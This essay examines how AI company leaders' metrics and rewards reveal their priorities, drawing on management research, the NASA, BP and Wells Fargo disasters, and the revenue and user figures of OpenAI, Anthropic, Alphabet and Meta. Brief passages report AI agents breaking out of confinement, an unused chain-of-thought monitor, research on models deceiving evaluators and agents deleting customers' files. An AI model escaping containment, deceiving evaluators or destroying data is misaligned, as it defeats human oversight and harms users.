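# What AI company leaders measure and reward, and what it shows about their priorities

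## Why do the numbers a leader watches matter?

A small group of companies builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and their executives make decisions partly based on numbers. They track users, revenue, how their models rank on public tests, when the next model will come out and how much computing power they have secured. They also keep some measures of how dangerous a model might be or how often it misbehaves. A few of these numbers appear in press releases and investor filings, while others become public only when someone leaks a memo.

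All of these companies say that safety matters to them, so their statements do little to tell them apart. The numbers executives track from week to week may give outsiders better evidence of their priorities. That depends on how the numbers influence employees and how easily a company could produce flattering ones.

### The companies and what they sell

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and earns its money from subscriptions, sales to businesses and, increasingly, advertising. It has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million pay, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic sells its Claude models mainly to software developers and businesses, and listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent, which earns most of its money from advertising and also rents out computing power. Meta,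 which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now belongs to SpaceX, whose older businesses are rocket launches and satellite internet. OpenAI and Anthropic must therefore fund their models with revenue from them and money from investors, while the other three developers are part of companies with other income.

### Metric, target and safety threshold

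A metric is a number that somebody tracks regularly, whether or not anyone has set a goal for it. One example is ChatGPT's weekly active users, the number of people who used it at least once in a week.

A target is a value that a metric should reach, usually by a set date. OpenAI had a revenue target for the last quarter of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company's run-rate (or annualised) revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the target, which puts the target a little above $60 billion. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year.

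A safety threshold is a level of risk or capability at which a company must add protections to a model or stop. Companies set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are policies describing the dangers they test for and how they will respond. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, set one threshold at the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, and required safeguards before the company released any model that reached it.

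Targets and safety thresholds motivate people differently. Staff try to reach a target, and they count each step closer as progress. Crossing a safety threshold brings extra work and perhaps a delay, so a team with a deadline has some reason to hope that its test results stay below the threshold. A metric with no goal attached may have no effect on staff, or it may have a strong one if the chief executive asks about it every week.

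### Schein's claim about attention

The best-known account of why the numbers a leader watches matter comes from Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture*, Schein (1983) described culture as the basic assumptions that a group develops in coping with its problems and teaches to newcomers as the correct way to see things. He distinguished them from the philosophy a founder writes in a charter. In his view, leaders pass on these assumptions mainly through what they regularly attend to, measure and control, and what they reward, and much less through the values they state. *Embedding Mechanisms*, drawing on the 2010 edition of his book, lists his other primary mechanisms as how leaders react to crises and allocate resources, what they model and teach, and whom they recruit,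 promote and expel.

In 1983 Schein named three messages as the most potent: leaders' own example, what they pay attention to and how they react to critical events. He did not include pay, and the emphasis on rewards came later. So an outsider who looks only at bonus schemes could miss a lot.

Schein drew on his observation of a dozen or more entrepreneurs. One founder, who had built a chain of supermarkets and department stores, telephoned the office at a set time every day of his holidays to ask what was going on, and still did so in semi-retirement. Another, who ran a manufacturing company, publicly scolded any manager who overran a budget without warning him, whatever the cause. His managers learned that he could forgive poor results but not being out of touch. Official messages in these companies consistently stressed product quality, and a visitor would have thought it a clear priority.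 Schein could see only from inside that some of the founders' own demands forced compromises on quality.

Still, these are one observer's cases, with no comparison group. Health-care researchers have measured something narrower, an organisation's climate, which *Assessing the organizational context for EBP implementation* defines partly by the behaviours that staff "see being rewarded, supported, and expected". *Elucidating the influence of supervisors’ roles on implementation climate* reports that supervisors tended to emphasise a new practice and spend more time on it in teams with a stronger climate for it. That fits Schein's account, although keen teams may also lead their supervisors to spend more time on the practice.

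*Leadership as decision architecture* reports that leaders in care settings who directed their organisation's attention towards using less physical restraint achieved better outcomes than leaders who concentrated on compliance and audit. Measurement seems to do less without visible interest from leaders. The review also cites a study in which front-line managers reported markedly lower rates of restraint than their staff did, so the figures that reach senior leaders can look better than those staff would give.

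The idea that a leader passes culture down is also open to objection. *Unsafe at any AUC*, a July 2026 paper on what AI developers could learn from past technological disasters, cautions against treating safety culture as a tool to deploy. It describes culture as the frame that makes certain actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. On this view, a chief executive who adds a safety figure to the weekly report may not change what a junior engineer dares to do. This seems right, and it limits how much anyone should read into the existence of a safety metric.

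### How staff read a number

Employees rarely get a ranked list of their company's priorities. They work the ranking out from the occasions on which a number has consequences.

If a number opens the weekly meeting, every manager in the room may have to explain a fall in it, so each of them checks it beforehand and asks the team below about it. A measure that nobody looks at has no such effect, however good it is. In 2026, for example, OpenAI admitted that it already had a warning tool that monitored its models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before acting), but had not switched it on because it had underestimated the models. The admission appears in 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story. The company paused the training of stronger models only after some of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of their confinement.

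Emergency memos are rarer and staff remember them. On 1 December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 model had closed the gap, Fortune (2025) reported. He called for a "surge" of effort and told staff to delay work on AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reported that daily calls and temporary transfers between teams followed. Staff could see that a rival's better product was reason enough to delay other work, and that improving ChatGPT came ahead of a new source of income.

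A year later, on 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's "north star" was now "time-discounted revenue", the present value of the revenue it expects in future. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, reports that he classed weekly users among the "proxy metrics" that still need "a second step to turn into revenue". OpenAI still plans to add users, but an engineer who had spent the code red improving the free version of ChatGPT would now have to argue that the same work would bring in revenue.

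Bonuses work more mechanically. When a formula gives most of its weight to sales and a little to everything else, the people whose pay depends on it can calculate how far a gain in sales makes up for losses elsewhere.

Whatever can delay a launch may show a leader's priorities most clearly, because a delay loses the company both sales and standing. 爱范儿 reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its next model, Astra, until new safety measures had passed. When staff see a safety check hold up a release, they learn that the check has force. If a release goes ahead before the check is finished, they learn that it doesn't, and later statements of values are unlikely to change their minds.

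Employees read punishments in the same way. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in an open letter to the company's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that if normal conduct could become grounds for sudden dismissal within a month, everyone was "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI disputes their account. The Associated Press reported that month that the company attributed the dismissals to a breach of trust and denied that they had to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Even if both accounts are sincere, colleagues might become more careful about whom they talk to.

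### Costly signals and cheap statements

Outsiders have a harder time than employees judging a leader's priorities, because they have fewer chances to watch and executives have every reason to present their priorities well. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on credibility in international politics, addresses the general problem that people discount what someone says about her private information when they know she has a motive to mislead. It belongs to a literature on solving this problem through costly actions.

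A costly signal is an action that is informative because a company with other priorities would be unlikely to pay for it. The condition is easy to write down. Let B be what a company gains when people believe that it puts safety first. Let c₁ be the cost of the action to a company that does put safety first, and c₂ the cost to one that puts growth first. The action separates the two kinds of company when

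c₁ ≤ B < c₂.

An action is evidence that a company prioritizes safety if a safety-minded company would find it worthwhile and a growth-minded one would not. A blog post about responsibility fails this test because either company could publish one while giving up almost nothing. An expensive action also fails if a growth-minded company would have taken it anyway.

A 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the idea to AI. One kind of signal is a pledge that would damage the maker politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. A published safety threshold is roughly of this kind, and its strength depends on how embarrassing it would be to break or rewrite it. Other signals cost money whatever happens next. The brief's example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude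 model until another company had released a similarly capable product, which gave up an early lead that Anthropic could not regain. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the brief's comparison with the release of ChatGPT was unfavorable to OpenAI.

Many statements in safety frameworks are easy to make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks and finds that most set a responsible tone from the top but rarely add specific commitments by the leadership. Meta, for example, scored 10% on this point because it promised to release models responsibly without detailing the risks or how it would manage them. Anthropic scored 50%.

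OpenAI's stock-market plans show how hard it can be to judge a leader's priorities. In September 2026 Altman said the company had put off its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, because it had to be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". The delay looks like a costly signal, because the company gives up, or at least postpones, a very large sum of money. But Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, also recalls a report from May that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had privately suggested waiting until 2027 because of missed revenue targets and heavy spending commitments. For those reasons, a company that cared only about its share price might also have waited.

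As a made-up example, suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to put safety or growth first. If a safety-first company would postpone in 8 cases out of 10 and a growth-first company with weak sales would postpone in 6 out of 10, a postponement raises the chance that safety comes first only from 50% to 57%. If a growth-first company would postpone in just 1 case out of 10, the same event would raise the chance to 89%. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the other kind of company would also have postponed, which is usually what outsiders know least about.

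### Two claims to keep apart

People who cite a company's metrics often claim both that a metric reveals what leaders want and that it changes what staff do, whatever leaders want. To test the first claim, an outsider has to ask who chose the metric, for what audience, and what else the leaders watch, while for the second it is enough to look at what employees did after the company introduced the metric. The second claim also covers Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it.

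A leader's reward system can predict what staff will do without showing what the leader wants. Schein's supermarket founder sincerely wanted to keep his best young managers and thought he was rewarding them well, but he gave them no shares and promoted relatives over them, and several of the best left. Leaders can also care about something that they have no number for. In *A Strategic Leader's Guide to Transforming Culture in Large Organizations* (2017), the US Air Force officers Schmidt and Slaughter suspected that top commanders could produce readiness statistics at once but would answer vaguely if asked about their organisation's culture. They thought commanders probably considered culture inessential or too hard to measure, and only the first of those reasons would show that it was a low priority.

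Brockman's memo is much clearer evidence of what staff will do than of what he wants. He ranked revenue as the most important business metric, but he also told staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" (Bloomberg, quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*) and kept room for long-term investments such as drug development. The effect on staff is clearer because the metric discounts income more the later it arrives. At an illustrative rate of 30% a year, $100 million that arrives in six months counts as about $88 million, and the same sum in two years counts as about $59 million. Brockman added that most projects should aim at a horizon of around six months. A team choosing between a feature that will sell by summer and a two-year study with no sales attached can see that the feature will be easier to justify, however he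 feels about the mission.

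## What happens to safety work when only other work is measured?

Economists have modelled the problem facing the team weighing a quick feature against a two-year study. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone with several duties when it can measure only some of them. They pointed out that a bonus makes people work harder and also directs their attention to whatever earns it. This helped them explain why so many firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff who respond to bonuses.

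One of their examples is the argument over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task, and effort is a burden to her. The employer cannot see her effort. It has measures of some tasks, which vary in accuracy, and no measures of others, and it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to those measures. Whether the bonus harms an unmeasured task depends mainly on whether doing more of the measured task makes the unmeasured one harder or easier.

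### A worked example

Take an engineer who divides her effort between measured work, m, such as shipping product features, and safety work that nobody measures, s, such as looking for ways in which a model could fail. Let b be the bonus for each unit of measured work. It could be money, but it could also be a better chance of promotion or the chief executive's attention. She chooses m and s to make this sum as large as possible:

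(1 + b)m + s − ½m² − ½s² − ½ms

The first two terms are her gains from the work. Even without a bonus, she gains 1 from each unit of either task because she cares about both. The squared terms are the burden of effort, which grows faster the more she does. The last term makes each task harder the more she does of the other, so every feature she ships makes further safety work a little harder for her.

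She stops adding effort to a task when the next bit would cost her as much as it brings. For measured work that happens when 1 + b = m + ½s, and for safety work when 1 = s + ½m. Solving the two equations together gives

m = (2 + 4b)/3 and s = (2 − 2b)/3.

| Bonus b | Measured work m | Safety work s | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

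Nobody has cut the reward for safety work, and the engineer cares about it as much as before. Her total effort is also 50% higher. An executive who saw only m would conclude that the bonus was a great success.

The best bonus for measured work is smaller when the company values safety work more. Suppose the company gains 1 from each unit of measured work and v from each unit of safety work. If the measure is exact, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces in this example to b = 1 − v/2. A company that puts no value on safety work (v = 0) sets the bonus at 1 and gets no safety work. One that values the two equally sets it at 0.5, and one that values safety work twice as highly as measured work pays no bonus. If the measure is noisy, the best bonus is smaller, because the bonus then makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck, and she wants compensation for that.

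A fully informed employer's bonuses would show how much it valued the work it couldn't measure. But real leaders may never have thought about how a revenue target affects safety work.

### When the result reverses

The example assumes that one person does both jobs and that the company has no measure of safety work. It also assumes that the engineer does some safety work for its own sake, just as Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that teachers would teach some thinking skills without extra pay. They also studied a case in which the worker cares only about total hours, not how they are split between the tasks. In that case, any bonus for the measured task, however small, reduces effort on the unmeasured one to zero. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is best. They thought this could explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common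 and annoying. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure.

The result reverses if the two tasks help each other. If the last term in the engineer's sum is +½ms instead of −½ms, the solution becomes m = 2 + 4b/3 and s = 2 + 2b/3, so safety work rises with the bonus, from 2.00 to 2.33 to 2.67. Without the term, safety work stays at 1 whatever the bonus.

It seems plausible that a revenue target could either help or hurt safety work at an AI company. Tests that catch an agent deleting a customer's files protect people and also help sell the agent, so a revenue target may well encourage them. Research on whether a future model could deceive its evaluators brings in no revenue this year, and it needs some of the same scarce engineers and computing power. A revenue target should crowd out this research much more than the tests, and the company could truthfully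 report spending more on safety while that happened.

Besides lowering the bonus, employers can split the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the others. A safety team without sales targets is one example. But some tasks are hard to separate. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that factory workers may always be able to trade care for speed. An engineer who notices an odd result the evening before a launch faces much the same choice.

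An employer that can't reward a task can instead make rules against the activities that compete with it. For example, an AI company can forbid releasing a model until testing is finished, and it doesn't have to measure how hard the testers tried. The two economists used such rules to explain some of the rigidity of bureaucracies.

The evidence in the 1991 paper is indirect. Electronics manufacturers tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent representatives when they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their extra sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. These patterns fit the model but do not test it against every rival explanation.

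### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the worked example the measure stays accurate, since the engineer does ship more features. A measure can also stop tracking what it was meant to represent. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He was describing the money supply, which had seemed to move predictably with other economic quantities until the authorities tried to use it to guide policy. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

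Campbell's law comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who was writing about social programmes in the same decade. He argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

A score can exaggerate a model's quality without anyone misbehaving. Suppose a company tests many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, and each score is the sum of real quality and luck, which both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 versions will on average score about 2.2 above the mean, but only 1.1 of that is quality. The best of 100 will score about 3.5 above it, with 1.8 from quality. Picking the top score still finds a better model, but the score exaggerates how much better, and the exaggeration grows with the number of versions tried. This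 was one of the complaints in the dispute over Meta's Llama 4. Manheim and Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), call this the regressional variant. A company can easily correct for it by testing the winner again on fresh questions and using the second score.

People can game a measure only if they know what it is and change their behaviour to suit it. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A new test would not have helped if she had obtained its answers too. Teachers who merely drop whatever the test leaves out behave more respectably, and their pupils' scores rise honestly, but the scores become a poorer measure of the pupils' education. To limit these problems, an employer has to make the reward smaller, check the work independently or measure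 more of it.

### NASA's countdown

In 2001 NASA was late and over budget with its space station. It set out to regain the trust of the White House and Congress, partly by launching a station section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the number of spare days in the schedule became one of the main metrics for judging the station and shuttle programmes. It typically filled more than half of the slides in the monthly briefings to NASA's head.

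Staff found spare days by reducing tests, doing tasks in parallel and planning to work through the holidays, and won praise for every day they found. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank and struck one of its booster rockets. NASA had classified every earlier foam loss that it had noticed from that part of the tank as an "in-flight anomaly", which required engineers to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. This time managers assigned a lesser "action" and let its due date slip beyond the next two flights.

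The second of those flights was Columbia. Foam from the same part of the tank hit its left wing on 16 January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts aboard. While Columbia was still in orbit, the manager who chaired the mission team was mostly asking what the strike meant for the next launch.

Senior managers told the board that there had been no undue pressure to hold the date. Workers said there had been a lot, and the board found that the evidence supported the workers. It was more cautious about the accident itself, concluding that the commitment to the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes. The investigators could not show that a different classification in October would have saved Columbia, although they thought managers might have responded differently. Their best-documented finding is the slow accumulation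 of small risks, each of which gained a few days. By December 2002 the managers themselves expected Node 2 to launch one to two months late, so they were taking these risks for a date they probably could not meet.

The countdown affected safety by giving staff a reason to label a problem an "action" rather than an "anomaly", which would have threatened the schedule. An AI company's staff face a similar choice when they decide whether a worrying test result counts as crossing a safety threshold.

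### BP's injury rate

BP measured safety at its Texas City refinery mainly by the number of recordable injuries each year per 100 full-time workers, and the figures looked good. This rate mostly reflects what the oil industry calls personal safety, which covers hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, depends on inspections, working alarms and well-maintained equipment. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower, and the flammable liquid that escaped caused an explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180.

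The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) found that cost categories made up 50% of the refinery's bonus plan and safety 10%. In 2003–2004, the injury rate was the plan's only safety measure. The refinery's process safety group tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and whether staff had resolved known problems, but none of these figures were included in managers' performance contracts or the bonus plan. BP aimed to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, at a site where much of the equipment was in disrepair.

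This is the multitask problem within safety work, because staff and managers worked on the kind of safety that was measured. The injury rate also could not reveal the risk of an explosion. Suppose one refinery has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 1-in-20 chance. The second still has a 60% chance of going ten years without an explosion, and its injury rate could be as low as the first one's throughout. Texas City did have more direct warnings. In earlier years, the same unit's vent stack had eight serious releases of flammable material, which neither BP nor the previous owner investigated.

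The Chemical Safety Board found that cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressures from BP's executives had impaired process safety, and that reliance on the injury rate had hidden the problem. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, studied all five of BP's US refineries and found that falling injury rates had given the company "a false sense of confidence". The panel had no mandate to establish the cause of the explosion, and it could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs.

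BP had been warned about its incentives some years earlier, after several incidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. In an account of the incidents quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Broadribb and colleagues (2004) blamed a focus on short-term cost reduction, which the indicators in performance contracts had reinforced. They wrote that cost pressure kept staff from asking the right questions, and "eventually staff stopped asking".

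### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

The American bank Wells Fargo tracked its cross-sell ratio, the average number of its products that each customer household used. Executives reported it to investors as proof of the bank's strategy and promoted a goal of eight products per household. This led to sales quotas for branch staff, whose pay and sometimes jobs depended on meeting them.

Some of them met the quotas by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found that staff had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. By then the bank had dismissed around 5,300 employees over such practices in roughly five years. In April 2017 its independent directors reported that the main cause was a distorted sales culture and performance management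 system, which, together with aggressive managers, pushed staff to sell unwanted products. They criticised the leaders of the retail bank for treating the problem as individual wrongdoing.

Wells Fargo staff neglected the customer's interest. The cross-sell ratio also stopped measuring what executives and investors thought it did, much as Campbell had predicted, because accounts that customers didn't want or know about inflated it. BP's injury rate, by contrast, may have been an accurate count of injuries.

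All these cases come from investigations of failures. An agency that counted down to a launch without an accident would not have prompted such an investigation. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel noted that other companies also relied on injury rates to judge process safety, and most of their refineries had no explosion. So the cases help show how a metric can do harm, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

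### The case for targets

A company that dropped its targets would not necessarily do more safety work. People without a clear goal may drift towards pleasant or prestigious work, which in AI research could easily mean building more capable models. In a 2002 review of 35 years of research, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, reported that people with specific, difficult goals did better than people told to do their best, by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations across several meta-analyses.

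Other researchers have studied what a goal displaces. Staw and Boettger (1990) gave students a paragraph to correct that had both grammar and content errors. Students given the goal of fixing the grammar tended to miss the content errors, while those told to do their best caught more of them. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had people make words from sets of letters and report their own results. Those who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than those told to do their best, even when no money depended on the goal, and especially when they had fallen just short.

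In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer, Galinsky and Bazerman argued from such findings that managers should prescribe goals as cautiously as a strong medicine. Locke and Latham replied the same year that this case relied on anecdotes and misread some of the studies. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Locke and Latham's average effects mostly concern the task that had the goal, while their critics worry about other tasks. The critics' concern is more relevant to a company that wants safety work as well as revenue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took a middle position, calling deadlines an important management tool but asking NASA to re-evaluate them regularly so that managers would recognise any risk they were adding to meet one.

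A company can measure safety too, but a poor safety metric may do more damage than none. Without the injury rate, BP's executives would at least have known that they had no figure for the risk of an explosion. NASA also had a reassuring number. Shortly after the foam strike of October 2002, its safety office estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same place. The calculation left out three known earlier losses and gave equal weight to the right side of the tank, where nobody had ever seen that part shed foam. The board counted a loss on about one flight in ten. An AI company that ties part of its bonuses to safety could be falsely reassured in the same way if it picked a number that is easy to improve.

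Baker's panel asked BP for a mixture of lagging indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong, and leading indicators, which track the condition of the defences beforehand, such as the share of instruments that staff have tested on time. The mixture helps because disasters are rare, and a refinery can miss inspections every month and explode once in 30 years. But staff can still game the leading indicators. Investigators at Texas City found that staff habitually ticked off safety procedures they had not carried out, so a count of completed procedures would also have looked healthy.

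## Which growth targets do AI companies set?

How much a revenue target crowds out other work depends on how ambitious it is, when it is due and how the company counts revenue. Companies publish past results, such as last quarter's sales or last month's users, but rarely their targets, which outsiders usually learn about through leaks. A missed target makes a better story than one that was met, so the leaks probably make these companies look worse at hitting their goals than they are.

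### OpenAI

OpenAI is privately held and does not publish full accounts, so its goals reach the public mainly through leaks. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal, for instance, that OpenAI had missed its revenue target in November 2026. Run-rate revenue, at about $50 billion, had barely moved in two months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Before that, sales had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of the newest model, GPT-6.2. Neither consumers nor businesses had raised their spending as much as OpenAI expected (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly. ChatGPT's annualised advertising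 revenue had reached $3 billion, about 6% of the total.

Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, mentioned a report from earlier in the year that OpenAI had missed some internal targets for both users and revenue. Friar, the chief financial officer, replied that the company was meeting its objectives and saw a "vertical wall of demand". Both statements could be accurate if the internal targets were higher than the objectives she had in mind. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT asked staff to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at about that time, according to Kahn (2025) in Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. It has since added another 400 million.

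### Anthropic and run-rate revenue

Anthropic had to disclose far more when it filed its prospectus in October 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, describes how the company calculates its headline number. Most customers pay by usage and others pay a monthly subscription, so the formula has two parts:

run-rate revenue = 13 × (usage fees in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

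Anthropic's formula multiplies customers' usage spending over 28 days by 13, which covers 364 days. On 31 October 2026, the annualized total was about $81 billion, roughly $10 billion more than a month before. If the whole rise came from usage, customers spent only about $770 million more in the latest 28 days than in the earlier period. Anthropic warned in the filing that holidays can move the figure, that nobody has independently verified it and that it is not a forecast.

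For a company growing this fast, the run rate is far higher than the past year's revenue. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Kahn had written in early December that the company was on track for close to $10 billion. Its recorded revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), which draws on a leaked draft of the prospectus.

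The quarterly figures in Anthropic's published filing are consistent with both the $9 billion run rate and the $4.6 billion in revenue for 2025. Anthropic took in about $1.2 billion in the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, which leaves about $2 billion for the fourth. Four such quarters would make $8 billion, and the run rate on the last day of a quarter of rapid growth should be somewhat higher than that. Growth late in the year is therefore enough to explain the gap between the two figures.

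Anthropic's $9 billion run rate was twice its actual annual sales, but it was far too low as a forecast for 2026, when the company recorded $33.2 billion in the first nine months. OpenAI's run rate has been flat since September, so for now it should be close to the company's actual annual revenue, provided the two firms calculate it in a similar way. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure, but Landymore describes a method much like Anthropic's, which adds subscription income to a projection from recent usage.

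Differences in accounting also weaken comparisons between the two. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company can count everything customers pay there (gross) or only what remains after the cloud provider takes its share (net). Futurum Group objects that Anthropic's gross figures look larger than those of rivals that report net. The effect is probably too small to change the ranking. As an illustration, if the cloud providers kept a fifth of the money from half of Anthropic's sales, $81 billion would become about $73 billion, still well above OpenAI's $50 billion.

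Anthropic also reports how much its customers spend. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from just over 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 had brought in over $1 million, and about 250 over $10 million. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same customers had a year earlier.

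The company gave investors no forecast in the prospectus, but earlier forecasts have leaked. Kahn reports that in August 2025 it told investors it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026, a figure it passed by September. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the company expected to bring in $10.9 billion in the second quarter, and it recorded $11.6 billion. It is unfair to compare this record with OpenAI's, which looks much worse, because executives have good reason to give investors a forecast they will beat and staff a target they may miss.

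Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), who notes that lower prices and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet and Meta mostly report how many people use their AI and how heavily. In October 2025 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that Google's products were processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, over 20 times as many as a year earlier. (A token is a chunk of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one.) In February 2026 he said the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users.

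Meta's main usage metric is the number of people who open at least one of its apps, such as Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, on a given day. It averaged 3.58 billion in December 2025. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg took the unusual step of setting a public target, saying he expected an AI assistant to reach more than a billion people that year and expected it to be Meta AI. By May he was reporting a billion monthly users. That number partly reflected the assistant's placement inside apps that billions of people already used.

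| Metric | Figure | Target or report | Leaked or published | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, run-rate revenue | About $50 billion, some 20% short | Missed target | Leaked; Forlini, from the Wall Street Journal | End of November 2026 |
| OpenAI, daily ChatGPT users | Up 5% by the end of 2025 | Target | Leaked; New York Times | October 2025 |
| Anthropic, run-rate revenue | About $9 billion | Report | Published by the company; Futurum Group | End of 2025 |
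| Anthropic, recorded revenue | Nearly $4.6 billion | Report | Leaked draft prospectus; PYMNTS | Full year 2025 |
| Anthropic, revenue for 2026 | Up to $26 billion | Forecast to investors | Leaked; Kahn | August 2025 |
| Anthropic, run-rate revenue | About $81 billion | Report | Published prospectus; Ehsan | 31 October 2026 |
| Anthropic, customers worth $100,000 or more | More than 11,900 | Report | Published prospectus; Rijo | 30 September 2026 |
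| Alphabet, tokens per month | More than 1.3 quadrillion | Report | Published; earnings call | October 2025 |
| Alphabet, monthly Gemini app users | More than 750 million | Report | Published; earnings call | February 2026 |
| Meta, users of an AI assistant | More than 1 billion in 2025 | Target | Published; Zuckerberg to investors | January 2025 |
| Meta, daily users of its apps | 3.58 billion | Report | Published results | December 2025 |

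### What each number rewards

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Many of them pay by the token, so the company earns more when a customer gives Claude more work. Staff with a revenue target should therefore want models that firms trust with long, expensive tasks, and customers that check their bills will complain about wasted tokens. Net revenue retention creates the same incentive, because it rises only when existing customers spend more.

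Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued to Kahn that selling to businesses gives a company better incentives on safety. He said firms that depend on consumers end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which rewards addictive products and leads to "AI slop" and chatbot girlfriends. He was criticising his competitors, but his reasoning is sound, though limited. A company's count of daily users rises when people come back, whether because yesterday's answer was good or because the chatbot was pleasant company. If they see advertisements when they return, the company earns money in both cases.

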